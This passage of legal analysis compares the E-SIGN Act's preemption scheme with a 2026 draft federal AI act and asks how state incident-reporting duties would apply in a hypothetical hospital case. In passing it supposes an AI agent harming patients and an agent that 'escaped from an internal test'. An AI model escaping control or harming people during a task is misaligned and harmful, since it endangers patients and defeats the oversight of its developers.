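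In a federation, the national legislature can decide which laws give way, a power no international body has. Congress used this power in an unusual way in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The act makes electronic signatures and contracts valid in interstate and foreign commerce, but lets a state replace the main federal rule by enacting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as the Uniform Law Commission approved it in 1999. A state may also write its own alternative if it is consistent with the federal act and does not favour a particular technology.

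E-SIGN gave state legislatures a reason to leave the uniform text unchanged, because a state that added its own exceptions risked having federal law override them. UNCITRAL could only ask countries to change its model law as little as possible. E-SIGN also let traders in New York, which never enacted the uniform act, rely on federal law for their interstate deals. It is unclear how many states E-SIGN persuaded, since many had already acted or were about to.

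The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, general laws would survive, and so would rules on what happens after release, such as how companies offer and use AI systems. This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. But it would still block a state's law on model development even if the state had copied the best available text.

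In the hospital case, the developer might then owe one American report instead of three. It would go to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation by 2 March, because the draft allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the state duties might still apply, because the agent was running on a model already on sale. Illinois could argue that a duty to report what a released model did to patients concerns the model's use, not its development. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had escaped from an internal test. The EU's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic depends on nearly the same boundary between testing and use, so drafters who wanted to avoid years of litigation would state expressly whether an escape counts as testing or use.

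The draft is not law. Its sponsors presented it as the start of a national conversation, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress meets. If a later version passed with the same three-year limit, the suspended state laws could come back into force when it expired, and developers would again have to follow several sets of rules.

Congress could instead copy E-SIGN and let states keep enforcing their own incident laws if they adopted a common text. The developer would then send the same report to three states, and each would keep the power to investigate harm to its own residents. If the common text covered more than incidents, Illinois might have to choose between its compulsory audits and its exemption from federal law.
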